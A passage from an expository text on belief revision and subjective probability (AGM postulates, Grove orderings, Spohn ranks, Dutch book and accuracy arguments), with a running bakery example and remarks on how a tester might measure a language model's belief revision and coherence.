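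*Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) sets out the assumptions behind these rules. They are that the agent gives the news precedence over its old beliefs, that it keeps as many of those beliefs as it can, and that the world does not change in the meantime. A tester can easily break the last assumption by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she learns that there is a book, but not if she learns that somebody has since put a book there. Theorists call the second kind of change updating and give it different rules. "The bakery has closed" could likewise be a correction or news of a recent change, and a model's answers about the lights may depend on how it reads the sentence.

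### Grove's theorem

Adam Grove proved in 1988 that the eight postulates correspond to an ordering of worlds. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, present a simplified version. Let $w \preceq v$ mean that $w$ is at least as plausible as $v$. The ordering is transitive, it compares every pair of worlds, and it allows ties. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When it learns $\varphi$, it moves to the most plausible worlds where $\varphi$ is true:

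$$[K \ast \varphi] = \min_{\preceq}\,[\varphi]$$

Here $[K]$ is the set of worlds where everything in $K$ is true. An agent satisfies the postulates exactly when it revises as if it had such an ordering.

We can recover the ordering by telling the agent that the actual world is either $w$ or $v$ and checking which of them it leaves open. Success and Consistency guarantee that it leaves open at least one. If it leaves $w$ open, then $w$ is at least as plausible as $v$. The supplementary postulates guarantee that the comparisons of different pairs form a single ordering.

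Suppose that Mira and Tom both believe that the bakery is open and that its lights are on. Mira thinks the lights are on a timer, and Tom thinks that the staff switch them on when they open. They might order the worlds as follows:

| Place | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_1$ (open, lights on) | $w_1$ (open, lights on) |
| 2 | $w_3$ (closed, lights on) | $w_4$ (closed, lights off) |
| 3 | $w_2$ (open, lights off) | $w_3$ (closed, lights on) |
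| 4 | $w_4$ (closed, lights off) | $w_2$ (open, lights off) |

If they learn that the bakery is closed, Mira moves to $w_3$ and still believes that the lights are on, while Tom moves to $w_4$ and believes that they are off. Someone who ranked $w_3$ and $w_4$ equally would become undecided about the lights. If they learn instead that the lights are off, Mira moves to $w_2$ and Tom to $w_4$. These are the two ways to resolve the original contradiction, and both satisfy all the postulates.

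Before they learn anything, Mira and Tom give the same answer to every yes-or-no question about $p$, $q$ and their combinations. All 13 orderings of the four worlds with $w_1$ alone at the top produce these same answers. To tell the orderings apart, a tester has to find out how the agent would revise its beliefs. Three comparisons are enough, one for each pair of the remaining worlds. In each comparison the agent can favour either world or neither, which gives 27 possible patterns, but only 13 come from an ordering. The other 14 are inconsistent in the ordinal format, even though the agent's current beliefs may be consistent. One example is a cycle in which $w_2$ ranks above $w_3$, $w_3$ above $w_4$ and $w_4$ above $w_2$.

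A tester might ask "If the bakery is closed, are its lights on?" instead of announcing that it is closed. The two are connected by the Ramsey test, inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, under which an agent accepts "if $\varphi$, then $\psi$" exactly when it would believe $\psi$ after revising by $\varphi$. But Gärdenfors proved that an agent cannot treat such conditionals as ordinary members of its belief set and also satisfy a set of plausible postulates for revision. One source of the conflict is Preservation. Suppose an agent is undecided about whether the bakery is closed but accepts that if the lights are off, it is closed. The agent then sees a customer being served. This is compatible with everything it believed, so Preservation would require it to keep the conditional. But it could reasonably drop the conditional and conclude that if the lights are off, the bakery is serving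 in the dark. Answers to "if" questions are therefore better treated as evidence about the ordering than as further beliefs to which the postulates apply.

The postulates also permit very forgetful agents. An agent could put $w_1$ at the top and tie all the other worlds. On learning that the bakery is closed, it would lose every belief that the news doesn't entail. Freund and Lehmann accept that the postulates don't require an agent to keep old beliefs when the news contradicts its belief set. A model that passes every AGM test may therefore still discard far more beliefs than necessary.

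### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors also proposed an ordering of propositions, called entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched than another if the agent is more reluctant to give it up. He tied entrenchment to a belief's value in inquiry. A scientist should usually give up a belief about a single fact before a belief in a law of nature, because the law explains more. On this view, an agent may be more confident in the less entrenched of two beliefs.

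Write $\varphi \le \psi$ for "$\varphi$ is at most as entrenched as $\psi$". Gärdenfors requires this relation to be transitive and to satisfy two further conditions:

$$\text{Dominance: if } \varphi \text{ entails } \psi, \text{ then } \varphi \le \psi$$

$$\text{Conjunctiveness: } \varphi \le \varphi\wedge\psi \ \text{ or } \ \psi \le \varphi\wedge\psi$$

He adds that, for a consistent agent, the propositions at the bottom of the ordering are exactly those it doesn't believe, and that only logical truths are at the top. By Dominance, a conjunction is at most as entrenched as each conjunct, since it entails both. It is also at least as entrenched as one of them, by Conjunctiveness, so it is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched conjunct. This is because an agent can give up a conjunction by giving up either conjunct, and it will give up the one it minds losing less.

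A conjunction is never less entrenched than its least entrenched conjunct, however long it is, but it is usually less probable than any of its conjuncts. If the bakery is open with probability 0.9 and the lights are on with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.72. A long conjunction of likely claims can be very unlikely.

In an ordering of worlds, a belief is more entrenched the further down we find the most plausible world where it is false. For Mira, "the bakery is open" first fails at $w_3$, in second place, and "the lights are on" first fails at $w_2$, in third place. The conjunction also first fails at $w_3$. If she learns only that at least one of the two beliefs is false, she gives up the belief that the bakery is open and keeps the one about the lights. Tom's beliefs both first fail at $w_4$, so they are equally entrenched and he gives up both.

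AGM takes the ordering as given, and Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. Nobody writes an entrenchment ordering into a language model, so a tester has to infer one from how the model revises. Almeida and Casals also point out that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which makes exact calculation infeasible for large applications, so it is practical to start with small lists of propositions.

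### Learning more than once

Grove's ordering determines what an agent should believe after one piece of news, but not how the agent should order the worlds afterwards. If a second piece of news is compatible with the revised beliefs, the AGM postulates require the agent to believe what it would have believed after learning both together. They barely constrain how the two revisions relate if the second piece contradicts those beliefs.

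Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that this permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and they propose four more postulates. In each, the agent learns $\varphi$ and then $\psi$:

- C1: If $\psi$ entails $\varphi$, then $(K \ast \varphi) \ast \psi = K \ast \psi$. Learning that some shop on the street is open, and then that the bakery is, has the same result as learning only about the bakery.
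- C2: If $\psi$ entails $\neg\varphi$, then $(K \ast \varphi) \ast \psi = K \ast \psi$. An agent that learns that the lights are on, and then that they are off, ends up as if it had learned only that they are off.
- C3: If $\varphi \in K \ast \psi$, then $\varphi \in (K \ast \varphi) \ast \psi$. If learning that it is Tuesday would make the agent believe that the bakery is open, it must still do so when the agent has already learned that the bakery is open.
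- C4: If $\neg\varphi \notin K \ast \psi$, then $\neg\varphi \notin (K \ast \varphi) \ast \psi$. If learning that it is Tuesday would not convince the agent that the bakery is closed, it must not do so after the agent has learned that the bakery is open.

Learning $\varphi$ must not change the order among the worlds where $\varphi$ is true or the order among those where it is false. It may raise the worlds where $\varphi$ is true relative to the others, but must not lower them.

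C1 to C4 still allow several ways to revise an ordering. Friedman and Halpern discuss an example of Darwiche and Pearl's in which someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. On closer inspection it is red, and then an expert says that it is a mammal. Two rules that satisfy C1 to C4 give different results for whether the observer should still believe that it is red. Suppose the observer at first considered red and non-red equally plausible, whether or not the animal was a bird. Under "natural revision", which Craig Boutilier proposed, learning that the animal is red moves only the most plausible red worlds to the top. The red bird comes first, but a red mammal and a non-red mammal remain tied, so after hearing from the expert the observer has no view on the colour. Under "lexicographic revision", every red world moves above every non-red world, so the observer still believes that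 the animal is red.

Forgetting the colour seems wrong in this example, but it can be right in others. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, describes a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, he should also give up the belief about its colour. The best rule seems to depend on whether the evidence for the colour relied on there being a bird, and the ordering of worlds doesn't record this.

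Liberatore also compares rules by the orderings they can reach. Starting from complete ignorance, an agent that uses only lexicographic revision can reach any ordering, but once it considers one world more plausible than another, it can never consider them equally plausible again.

C2 is the most disputed of the four postulates. Suppose an agent with no view about two shops learns that the bakery and the café are both open, and then that the bakery is closed. The second piece of news contradicts the first, so by C2 the agent must end up as if it had learned only that the bakery is closed. It loses its belief that the café is open, even though the second piece of news gave it no good reason to. This conflicts with Rohit Parikh's principle that news about one subject should not change beliefs about unrelated subjects. Aravanis et al. (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach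 for Iterated Belief Revision*, investigate the conflict and also show that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow more ways of revising than orderings of worlds can capture. They conclude that an ordering is not enough to represent a belief state.

### Ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn added distances to the ordering. A ranking function $\kappa$ assigns each world a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity. The number measures how surprising it would be if that world were the actual one, and at least one world has rank 0. A proposition has the rank of its least surprising world, so the rank of a disjunction is the lower of two ranks:

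$$\kappa(\varphi \vee \psi) = \min(\kappa(\varphi), \kappa(\psi))$$

An agent believes $\varphi$ if $\kappa(\neg\varphi) > 0$, and $\kappa(\neg\varphi)$ is the firmness of the belief. The rank of one proposition given another comes from subtraction:

$$\kappa(\psi \mid \varphi) = \kappa(\varphi \wedge \psi) - \kappa(\varphi)$$

In *RankPL*, Rienstra (2017) compares these rules with those of probability. The minimum replaces addition, and subtraction replaces the division that conditionalization uses to calculate a new credence. The minimum rule also has the same effect as the conjunction rule for entrenchment. If an agent believes two propositions with a certain firmness, it believes their conjunction at least that firmly.

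Suppose Mira assigns rank 0 to $w_1$, 1 to $w_3$, 2 to $w_2$ and 3 to $w_4$. She believes that the bakery is open with firmness 1 and that the lights are on with firmness 2. The rank of the lights being off is $3-1=2$ given that the bakery is closed and $2-0=2$ given that it is open. Whether the bakery is open therefore makes no difference to her view of the lights, as we would expect if they are on a timer. We can't tell this from her ordering alone, because some other ranks with the same ordering would make the two numbers differ.

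When an agent learns $\varphi$, Spohn's rule shifts the worlds where $\varphi$ is true as a block until the best of them has rank 0, and shifts the remaining worlds until $\varphi$ has a chosen firmness $\alpha$:

$$\kappa_{\varphi,\alpha}(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w)-\kappa(\varphi) & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true in } w \\ \kappa(w)-\kappa(\neg\varphi)+\alpha & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is false in } w \end{cases}$$

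If Mira learns with firmness 2 that the bakery is closed, $w_3$ moves to 0, $w_1$ and $w_4$ to 2, and $w_2$ to 4. If she then learns with firmness 1 that it is open, all four worlds return to their original ranks. The rule covers any number of revisions, including reversals, but someone has to choose the firmness $\alpha$. Darwiche and Pearl used a version that gives newly accepted news a firmness of 1. Friedman and Halpern consider this choice arbitrary and know of no well-motivated general way to set $\alpha$.

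Hild and Spohn (2008) show in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* that the distances between ranks are meaningful for an agent that satisfies certain laws when it repeatedly gives up beliefs. One can reconstruct the agent's ranks from that behaviour up to multiplication by a constant, so it is meaningful to call one belief twice as firm as another. The measurement requires sequences of changes, so a single revision in a conversation can reveal part of the ordering but not the distances.

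### Belief sets and epistemic states

Friedman and Halpern argue that the AGM notation $K \ast \varphi$ wrongly implies that an agent's new beliefs depend only on its old beliefs and the news. Mira and Tom have the same belief set but end up with different beliefs after the same news. Giving each of them a different revision operation may not fix this, because learning something can change how strongly they hold their beliefs, and the operation that suits them before a revision may not suit them afterwards. Friedman and Halpern therefore distinguish the belief set from the epistemic state, which also includes the ordering or the ranks, and apply revision to the epistemic state.

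The distinction between belief sets and epistemic states resolved a technical dispute. Freund and Lehmann proved that C2 contradicts the AGM postulates. Suppose an agent learns a contradiction and then a logical truth. After the contradiction, it believes everything, whatever it believed before. If revision depends only on the belief set and the new information, every agent must then have the same beliefs after learning the logical truth. But C2 requires each agent to end up as if it had learned only the logical truth, so a consistent agent must return to its original beliefs. Both can hold only if all consistent agents started with the same beliefs. The proof fails for epistemic states because two agents can share a belief set and still be in different states. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 paper restates the AGM postulates for epistemic states.

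Friedman and Halpern also question a consequence of the AGM postulates, that learning something one already believes changes nothing. In their example, an agent has the same ranks as Mira. If it learns that at least one of its two beliefs is false, it keeps the belief about the lights and gives up the belief that the bakery is open. If it first observes that the bakery is open and treats this observation as certain, its belief set stays the same. But when it then learns that at least one of the two beliefs is false, it keeps the belief about the bakery and gives up the one about the lights. Similarly, a tester who confirms a model's answer partway through a conversation may change how the model revises its beliefs later, even if none of its current answers change.

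### News that an agent may reject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates, because an agent may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept. Friedman and Halpern describe a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. If she drops a five-kilogram textbook and a tiny novel from the Tower of Pisa and they land together, she probably won't abandon her theory, though she might after several such experiments.

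A model that always satisfied Success would believe whatever the last user told it, and chatbot users often make false claims. One response is to treat the model as learning only that the user made the claim, much as Friedman and Halpern suggest treating a sensor's reading as certain and the state of the world behind it as uncertain. If a user writes that the bakery is closed, the model can satisfy Success by accepting that the user wrote this, and still believe that the bakery is open. But then a tester cannot check Success just by asserting something and asking whether the model agrees.

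Another response is to change the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several operations that allow an agent to reject news:

- In screened revision, which Makinson proposed, the agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision, and it accepts only news that is consistent with them.
- In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises as usual if the news is in a set of credible propositions, and otherwise changes nothing.
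- In selective revision, the agent may accept part of the news. Told that the bakery has closed because of a ghost, it might accept only that it has closed.

A model that rejects news can still break these rules. Under credibility-limited revision, for example, a model that rejects the news that the bakery is closed should also leave its belief about the lights unchanged.

Ranks let beliefs change more gradually. Rienstra describes a form of conditioning in which the news has a strength, and the agent improves the rank of $\varphi$ relative to $\neg\varphi$ by that amount. Suppose an agent believes with firmness 3 that the bakery is closed, and receives several messages of strength 1 that it is open. After one message it still believes the bakery is closed, but with firmness 2. After three it is undecided, and after four it believes the bakery is open. This is roughly how the scientist at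 Pisa should react to repeated experiments. Rienstra notes that the order of the messages makes no difference under this rule, and that two equally strong messages cancel out if they contradict each other. However, the agent also needs to judge whether its sources are independent, because four copies of the same rumour should not count as four messages.

### Suspending a belief and regaining it

AGM also covers contraction, written $K \div \varphi$, in which an agent gives up a belief without accepting its opposite. Revision then has two steps. The agent gives up $\neg\varphi$ and adds $\varphi$:

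$$K \ast \varphi = (K \div \neg\varphi) + \varphi$$

The most debated postulate for contraction is Recovery, which requires an agent that gives up a belief and then regains it to get back everything it lost:

$$K \subseteq (K \div \varphi) + \varphi$$

This seems right for someone who briefly doubts that she has a dollar in her pocket. It seems wrong in another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra had a child. By Recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. So the reader must have kept the belief that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son, although the novel was the only reason for it.

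Recovery is hard to drop without causing other problems. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called severe withdrawal. Under this rule, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well. If a scholar can give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then she cannot give up her belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

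The dispute over Recovery matters less for revision. The suspicious beliefs that Recovery preserves all have the form "if $\varphi$, then $\psi$". If the agent then accepts that $\varphi$ is false, it must accept all of these conditionals anyway, provided "if" is read as the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. Recovery therefore matters for tests that ask a model to set a belief aside and later restore it, but not for tests that tell the model the belief is false.

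### Belief bases

A belief set does not distinguish beliefs the agent arrived at independently from those it inferred. A belief base contains only the independent beliefs and is usually not closed under logical consequence. The agent revises the base and then works out what follows from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's belief about Smith follows from his beliefs that the party will support the subsidy and that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still believes Smith will vote for it, while Bob believes she won't. They differ as Mira and Tom do, but the explanation refers to their reasons.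 A defender of belief sets can reproduce the result by giving Abe and Bob different orderings, so a single revision doesn't show which description is correct.

Bases avoid the problem about Cleopatra, because a belief that rested only on the novel disappears with its support. But how a base is revised also depends on how its beliefs are divided up. When an agent learns that the bakery is closed, it can drop "the bakery is open" and keep "the café is open" if its base contains them as separate items. If its base contains only "the bakery and the café are open", it loses both. A tester may therefore get different revisions from a language model depending on whether two facts are put in one sentence or in two.

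A base can also contain a contradiction without containing every proposition, whereas an inconsistent belief set contains them all. There are therefore many inconsistent bases but only one inconsistent belief set. If a model accepts that the bakery is open, that it is closed and that Paris is in France, its base can contain just these three claims. The model can restore consistency by removing one of the claims about the bakery, without changing its belief about Paris.

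## Belief as subjective probability

The main difference between the numerical format and the ordinal one is that credences add up. In a plausibility ordering, ten unlikely reasons for the bakery to be closed make its closure no more plausible than the most likely of them does alone.

### The axioms and conditional credence

Let $C(A)$ be an agent's credence in the proposition $A$. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they satisfy three axioms:

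- $0 \le C(A) \le 1$.
- $C(A) = 1$ if $A$ is a logical truth.
- $C(A \vee B) = C(A) + C(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true.

The modern mathematical form of probability theory comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe*. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) examines the book's origins. If an agent's credences $C$ satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, then $C(\neg A) = 1 - C(A)$, and the agent's credence in a proposition is never higher than its credence in anything the proposition entails.

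With finitely many worlds, we can construct any coherent set of credences by dividing a total of 1 among the worlds. The credence in a proposition is then the sum over the worlds where it is true. For the bakery, one such division is:

| World | Credence |
|---|---|
| $w_1$ (open, lights on) | 0.72 |
| $w_2$ (open, lights off) | 0.08 |
| $w_3$ (closed, lights on) | 0.08 |
| $w_4$ (closed, lights off) | 0.12 |

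This agent has a credence of 0.8 that the bakery is open and also 0.8 that the lights are on. Its conditional credence in $A$ given $E$ is the share of its credence in $E$ that falls on worlds where $A$ is also true:

$$C(A \mid E) = \frac{C(A \wedge E)}{C(E)}$$

Its credence that the bakery is open is therefore $0.72/0.80 = 0.9$ given that the lights are on, and $0.08/0.20 = 0.4$ given that they are off.

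The second axiom brings back logical omniscience, because it requires a coherent agent to be certain of every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* mentions a weaker version that covers only the truths of propositional logic and a stronger one that covers all necessary truths, including those of arithmetic.

### The Dutch book argument

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that the bakery is open and 0.3 that it is not, and will pay those amounts for bets that return one unit if the bakery is open and if it is not, respectively. It pays 1.2 for the two bets. Exactly one of them wins, so it receives 1 and loses 0.2 whether or not the bakery is open. If its credences were 0.6 and 0.3, a bookmaker would buy both bets from the agent instead. The agent would collect 0.9 and pay out 1, losing 0.1.

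A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing, and Bruno de Finetti developed it. The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent treats its credences as fair prices for bets, and those credences violate the probability axioms, someone can construct a Dutch book against it. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss at prices that satisfy the axioms.

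The size of the loss also measures how incoherent the credences are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result: the highest guaranteed profit from trading at most one bet in total equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. In the example, a bookmaker who sells half of each bet makes 0.1, and the nearest coherent credences are 0.8 and 0.2, which differ from the originals by 0.1 each. Checking a long list of propositions for coherence is NP-complete, so a tester will usually check small groups, such as a claim and its negation.

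Critics question whether credences are betting prices. An incoherent agent can avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. If it accepts either side of a bet at the same price, it might also make a sure gain, by selling bets on a claim and its negation for a total of 1.2 and paying out only 1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He repairs the Dutch book argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, since a coherent agent will then also take a sure gain when offered one.

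The argument also assumes that an agent that would accept each bet on its own will accept them all together. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two bets but not on both. Credences in logical truths pose a different problem. If someone has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable, but a bookmaker who knows the answer can exploit them.

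Ramsey's remarks suggest a reading that doesn't depend on actual losses. The two bets on the bakery are together worth exactly one unit whatever happens, but the agent values them at 1.2, so it values the same thing differently depending on how someone describes it. David Christensen goes further in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* and treats incoherence as a defect in the beliefs themselves. He suggests that believing $P$ more strongly than "$P$ or $Q$" is much the same kind of fault as believing $P$ and disbelieving "$P$ or $Q$". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that bets only reveal a defect in credences combined with a way of valuing options, but accepts that the argument works given a link between the two. A reading that doesn't depend on losses is more useful for a language model, which may not want money. A tester can compute a Dutch book from the model's reported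 credences without placing any bets.

A model is also open to a Dutch book if its credence in a proposition changes with the wording. Dragonevskiy proves that perfect training on text can produce such credences. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who says that the bakery is open and half from one who says that it is closed. The first author wrote 70% of the formal text and 30% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives "open" a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. If the model bets at these probabilities, a trader can buy a $1 bet on "open" from it for $0.30, sell the bet back for $0.70, and make $0.40 whether or not the bakery is open. More data would not help, because the model's predictions are already perfect.

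Dragonevskiy grants that style is evidence about the author, but points out that when a user asks the question, the user's choice of style is not evidence about the bakery. This is a precise version of Hofweber and colleagues' worry that an inconsistent model may be a good model of inconsistent text.

### The accuracy argument

Another argument for coherence involves no bets. It scores credences by how close they are to the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score adds up the squared differences. For the credences in "the bakery is open" and "the bakery is not open", the totals are:

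| Credences | If open | If not open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$ | $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.30$ |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$ | $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$ |

The coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, has a lower error whether or not the bakery is open, so the agent can tell that it is more accurate without knowing which is the case. More generally, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower error in every world, but no credences improve on coherent ones in this way.

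The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that the theorem requires a continuous and "strictly proper" measure of accuracy. Under a strictly proper measure, every coherent agent expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. The argument fails if we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, because both pairs then have an error of 0.4 if the bakery is open and 1.6 if it isn't. Plain differences are not strictly proper, because an agent with a credence of 0.8 would expect a smaller error from a credence of 1.

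James Joyce defends strict propriety by arguing that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some evidence. If an agent that held those credences on that evidence expected other credences to be at least as accurate, it could rationally switch to them. Hájek has criticised this defence.

Other critics accept the measure but deny that accuracy alone determines which credences someone should have. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone whose only evidence about a trick coin is that its chance of landing heads is 0.7. Her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is certain to be more accurate has a different credence in heads, so to adopt one she would have to give up the only credence that matches her evidence. The accuracy argument also assumes that a person's credences do not affect whether the propositions they are about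 are true. Suppose a mind-reader will make a proposition true if someone has certain incoherent credences, and will otherwise make that person's credences inaccurate. The incoherent credences are then the most accurate ones to have.

### Conditionalization

An agent that learns $E$ for certain, and nothing more, should adopt its old conditional credences given $E$:

$$C_{\text{new}}(A) = C_{\text{old}}(A \mid E)$$

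This rule is called conditionalization. It removes the worlds where $E$ is false, as in the categorical format, and then scales up the remaining credences so that they add up to 1. If the agent in the first table learns that the lights are on, it rules out $w_2$ and $w_4$, and its credence that the bakery is open rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

The same rule has a convenient form in terms of odds, the ratio of the credence in $A$ to the credence in its negation:

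$$\frac{C(A \mid E)}{C(\neg A \mid E)} = \frac{C(A)}{C(\neg A)} \times \frac{C(E \mid A)}{C(E \mid \neg A)}$$

The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the bakery is open. It thinks the lights are on with probability 0.9 if the bakery is open and 0.4 if it is closed. Learning that the lights are on therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, to 9 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.9.

This form is useful for claims by unreliable sources. Suppose the same agent thinks that a user would write "the bakery is closed" with probability 0.9 if it were closed and 0.2 if it were open. The message reduces the odds that the bakery is open from 4:1 to about 0.89:1, a credence of about 0.47. The agent has conditionalized on receiving the message, not on its content. Miriam Schoenfield argues more generally that when evidence may be false, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize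 on having received it.

#### Uncertain evidence

Sometimes experience changes a credence without making anything certain. The agent may glimpse the bakery through heavy rain and end up with a credence of 0.5 that the lights are on. Richard Jeffrey's rule averages the old conditional credences using the new weights:

$$C_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i C_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i)\, C_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

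Here $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ are propositions of which exactly one is true. The credence that the bakery is open becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The new credence of 0.5 that the lights are on has to come from outside the rule, as the firmness does in Spohn's rule for ranks.

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the glimpse doesn't change how strongly the agent thinks the lights indicate an open bakery, though Jeffrey did not require this in every case. The accuracy approach does not clearly support his rule. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew suggest that, among the credences that fit the new evidence, the agent should choose those it expects to be most accurate. With the Brier score, this produces a different rule from Jeffrey's.

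#### Bets against other ways of updating

David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization. Suppose the agent plans to lower its credence that the bakery is open to 0.7, instead of raising it to 0.9, if it learns that the lights are on. Before it finds out, a bookmaker sells it three bets at prices it considers fair:

| Bet | Price | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open and lights on | 0.72 | 1 |
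| Lights off | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Lights on | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The agent pays 1.06. If the lights are off, it receives 0.9. If they are on, it receives 0.2 from the third bet, and the first bet is now a bet on the bakery being open. The agent sells this bet back to the bookmaker at its new price of 0.7, so it receives 0.9 and loses 0.16 in both cases.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know the agent's plan in advance. The argument therefore shows a problem with planning to violate conditionalization, but not with failing to follow it when the evidence arrives. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace give a related argument, also about plans, which shows that a coherent agent expects conditionalization to give it more accurate credences than any other plan.

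A bookmaker can also exploit reasonable agents by offering them bets at different times. In William Talbott's example, someone is almost certain that she ate spaghetti last night, but expects that in a year she will have forgotten and her credence will be only 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. A bookmaker could exploit the difference between the two credences, even though expecting to forget the dinner is no reason for her to doubt it now.

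#### Evidence with zero credence

If an agent has a credence of 1 that the bakery is open and then learns that it is closed, conditionalization requires dividing zero by zero, so the rule doesn't determine what the agent should believe. An agent that conditionalizes also becomes certain of everything it learns, so it can never use the rule to correct a mistaken observation. An AGM agent that learns something it had ruled out can use its plausibility ordering to revise its beliefs.

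If the list of worlds is finite, an agent can avoid the problem by giving every world a credence above 0. This may not be possible in general. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong, 2023) notes that if credences are real numbers, some possible events have a credence of 0. Another solution is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. An agent can then have a credence that the lights are on given that the bakery is closed, even if it is certain that the bakery is open.

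### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence concerns how an agent's credences fit together. Calibration concerns how well they match frequencies, and accuracy is closeness to the truth in each case. Suppose we ask about 100 bakeries, 80 of which are open:

| Credence in "open" | Credence in "closed" | Coherent? | Calibrated on "open"? | Mean squared error on "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every bakery | 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.16 |
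| 0.99 for every bakery | 0.01 | yes | no | 0.196 |
| 0.9 if it is open, 0.1 if it is closed | 0.1 or 0.9 | yes | no | 0.01 |
| 0.8 for every bakery | 0.4 | no | yes | 0.16 |

The agent in the first row is coherent and calibrated but can't tell open bakeries from closed ones. The agent in the third row tells them apart perfectly and is much more accurate, though its underconfidence makes it badly calibrated. A tester who asked only whether each bakery is open wouldn't discover that the last agent is incoherent.

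Dragonevskiy found coherence without good calibration in language models. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, credences within one question format were close to coherent, but a bettor could extract up to 0.15 per unit stake by combining formats or using negations. In a later experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, almost no measurable incoherence remained, but the model was almost certain of its answer on most questions. Extreme credences make coherence easy, because an agent that assigns 1 to an answer and 0 to its negation passes the negation test whether or not the answer is right.

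### Credence and belief about chance

A credence of 0.9 that a coin will land heads is different from a belief that its chance of landing heads is 0.9. Suppose a bag contains nine two-headed coins and one two-tailed coin, and someone draws a coin at random. An agent who knows this should have a credence of 0.9 that the coin will land heads. But it should be certain that the chance is not 0.9, since the chance is 1 if the coin is two-headed and 0 if it is two-tailed. A second agent has a single bent coin and knows that its chance of landing heads is 0.9, so its credence in heads should also be 0.9. If each agent sees its coin land heads once, the first should become certain that the same coin will land heads again, while the second should stay at 0.9.

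Lewis's Principal Principle connects credence and chance. Roughly, an agent with no better evidence about the outcome should satisfy

$$C(A \mid \text{the chance of } A \text{ is } x) = x$$

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out a betting argument for this principle alongside those for the axioms and conditionalization.

"The chance of heads is 0.9" is a proposition, so an agent can believe it in any format, including the categorical one. When a model writes that there is a 90% chance of rain, it may be expressing its own credence or repeating a forecast that it accepts. A tester can tell these apart by asking the model separately how likely rain is and how likely the forecast is to be right.

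### Comparative probability

An agent may be able to judge that one proposition is at least as likely as another without having a number for either. De Finetti proposed that such comparisons should be complete and transitive, that logical truths should rank above uncertain propositions and contradictions below them, and that the ordering should satisfy a condition now called quasi-additivity. If neither $A$ nor $B$ is compatible with $D$, then

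$$A \succsim B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A \vee D \succsim B \vee D$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as likely as". Adding the same possibility to both sides must not change the comparison if that possibility overlaps neither side. A plausibility ordering of worlds breaks this rule if we compare propositions by their most plausible worlds. For example, Mira ranks $w_3$ above $w_2$, but "$w_1$ or $w_3$" ties with "$w_1$ or $w_2$" because both contain $w_1$, her most plausible world.

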